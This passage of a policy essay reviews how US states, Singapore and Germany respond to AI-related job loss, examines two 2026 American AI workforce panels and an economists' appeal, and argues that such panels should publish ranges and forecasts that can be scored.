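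States have mostly responded by restricting the use of AI. Brookings reports that in 2025 Illinois banned replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI. California has defined community college faculty as human, and Oregon bars companies from advertising AI as a nurse. Several states have followed a 2024 California law requiring human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. These laws protect patients and students at least as much as workers, and they cover too few jobs to affect national employment. New York's governor has also appointed a FutureWorks Commission to recommend ways to protect workers.

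Singapore has done more to support people who lose their jobs. Since April 2025 it has paid up to S$6,000 over six months to laid-off workers who are looking for a job and earned no more than S$5,000 a month. In 2024 it gave every citizen aged 40 or over S$4,000 for training, and those who study full-time can also get up to S$3,000 a month. Workers don't have to prove that AI caused their job loss to get this support. But the earnings limit on the layoff payments excludes many of the better-paid office workers whose jobs are most exposed to AI.

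Germany tries to retrain people before they are laid off. Since April 2024, employees whose jobs are threatened by structural change can take time off for a course while the government replaces part of their lost pay, at the same rates as for short-time work. The employer pays for the course and must first reach an agreement with its union or works council. At least a fifth of the staff must need retraining, or a tenth at smaller firms. The scheme suits permanent changes to jobs better than short-time work does, but it doesn't help young people whom the firm never hires.

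### The new panels

Two private American panels now do some of the work that Congress gave to the automation commission in 1964. One of them, the Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce, began in June 2026 at the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute, two think tanks with different politics. Its chairs are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former Speaker of the House. It has a year to write policy playbooks for several possible futures and is seeking money from both companies and charities.

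The other panel has already finished. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness, set up this task force with the chipmaker NVIDIA. SCSP's president, an NVIDIA co-founder, and Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner chaired it (SCSP, 2026). SCSP's *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) lists Raimondo and OpenAI's head of policy for the United States and Canada among the members, so the two panels are not fully independent of each other.

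The task force's final report, SCSP's *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December 2026 with 19 recommendations. It found that AI had not caused mass unemployment and that the evidence on entry-level hiring was mixed. It recommends that the government set thresholds in advance and expand support for workers if those thresholds are met, and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics combine data from companies, states and colleges. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action*, the report also proposes changes to unemployment insurance, paid entry-level positions, special assistance for workers displaced by AI, and an "AI Prosperity Fund" with no stated size or funding source.

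NVIDIA would benefit from three of the recommendations, which would increase demand for its chips by giving more people access to AI, partly through subsidized accounts. The proposals may still be good, but readers should judge them knowing who sponsored them. The 1964 commission had a similar problem with Thomas Watson of IBM.

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and researchers, 15 of them Nobel laureates, signed an appeal called "We Must Act Now". Wilson (*More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*, 2026) reports that the appeal called for research and new institutions to steer AI toward complementing workers, but named no specific laws and gave no timetable for job losses. One organizer, Anton Korinek, works with Anthropic's economics team, and the signers include senior people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

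The Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964 made a much bolder forecast and proposed much bolder programs. Its forecast was wrong, whereas the 2026 appeal contains too little about jobs to be proved wrong. That is also why Daron Acemoglu could sign the appeal even though he expects AI to have only a small effect on productivity. Economists who disagree about the forecast can evidently still agree that governments should prepare.

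### Can a panel help?

In *AI's Empire*, Bernick (2026), who once ran California's employment department, reviews the state's employment panels since the 1960s and finds that they either made bad predictions or were too vague to use. In the early 1980s, after more than 900 industrial plants had closed, state task forces drew up plans for subsidized jobs in services and clean energy. The state never carried out the plans, and manufacturing employment rose anyway, from 1.82 million in 1980 to 1.98 million in 1990, partly in kinds of factories the task forces had not foreseen. A later commission set goals such as ending working poverty in its 2021 report but gave no details on how to reach them.

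He thinks the problem is that nobody can know in advance how technology, laws and tastes will change. When the online grocer Webvan failed in 2001, most people concluded that home delivery was impractical, but twenty years later it was booming.

Bernick is persuasive about predictions for particular industries, but total employment is weak evidence of how workers from those 900 plants fared, and panels outside California were often right that mass unemployment would not follow. His conclusion that governments should be ready to adapt as jobs change also supports triggers, which do not require predicting which industries will grow.

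A panel could meet some of his objections by showing how its results depend on its assumptions. The automation commission published its assumption that unemployment would be 3% in 1975, but gave only one projection. With the same labor force and 8.5% unemployment, it would have projected 83.7 million people in work instead of 88.7 million. The actual number was 84.8 million. An error in the commission's labor force figure makes its original projection look more accurate than it should, but a range would have shown readers how much the 88.7 million depended on a strong economy.

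Panels should also make forecasts that can be scored. Suppose a panel gives a 20% chance that unemployment will exceed 7% at some point before 2029. A common scoring method squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The panel would score 0.04 if unemployment stayed at or below 7%, and 0.64 if it rose above 7%. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a panel that averages above 0.25 over many questions has no useful skill. Each member should forecast separately, because an agreed figure can hide wide disagreement. An outside body should do the scoring.

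Someone also has to compare the forecasts with what happens. The automation commission disbanded after reporting in 1966, so its members never had to explain the unemployment of 1975. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) built on the Academies' 2017 study, which gave more continuity, but ChatGPT was released in the eight years between them. Anthropic suggests a small permanent government unit to track AI through the economy. Each year, such a unit could publish scores for its past forecasts, update its scenarios, and replace a third of its panel with new outside members, so that forecasters would not be the only judges of their own work.
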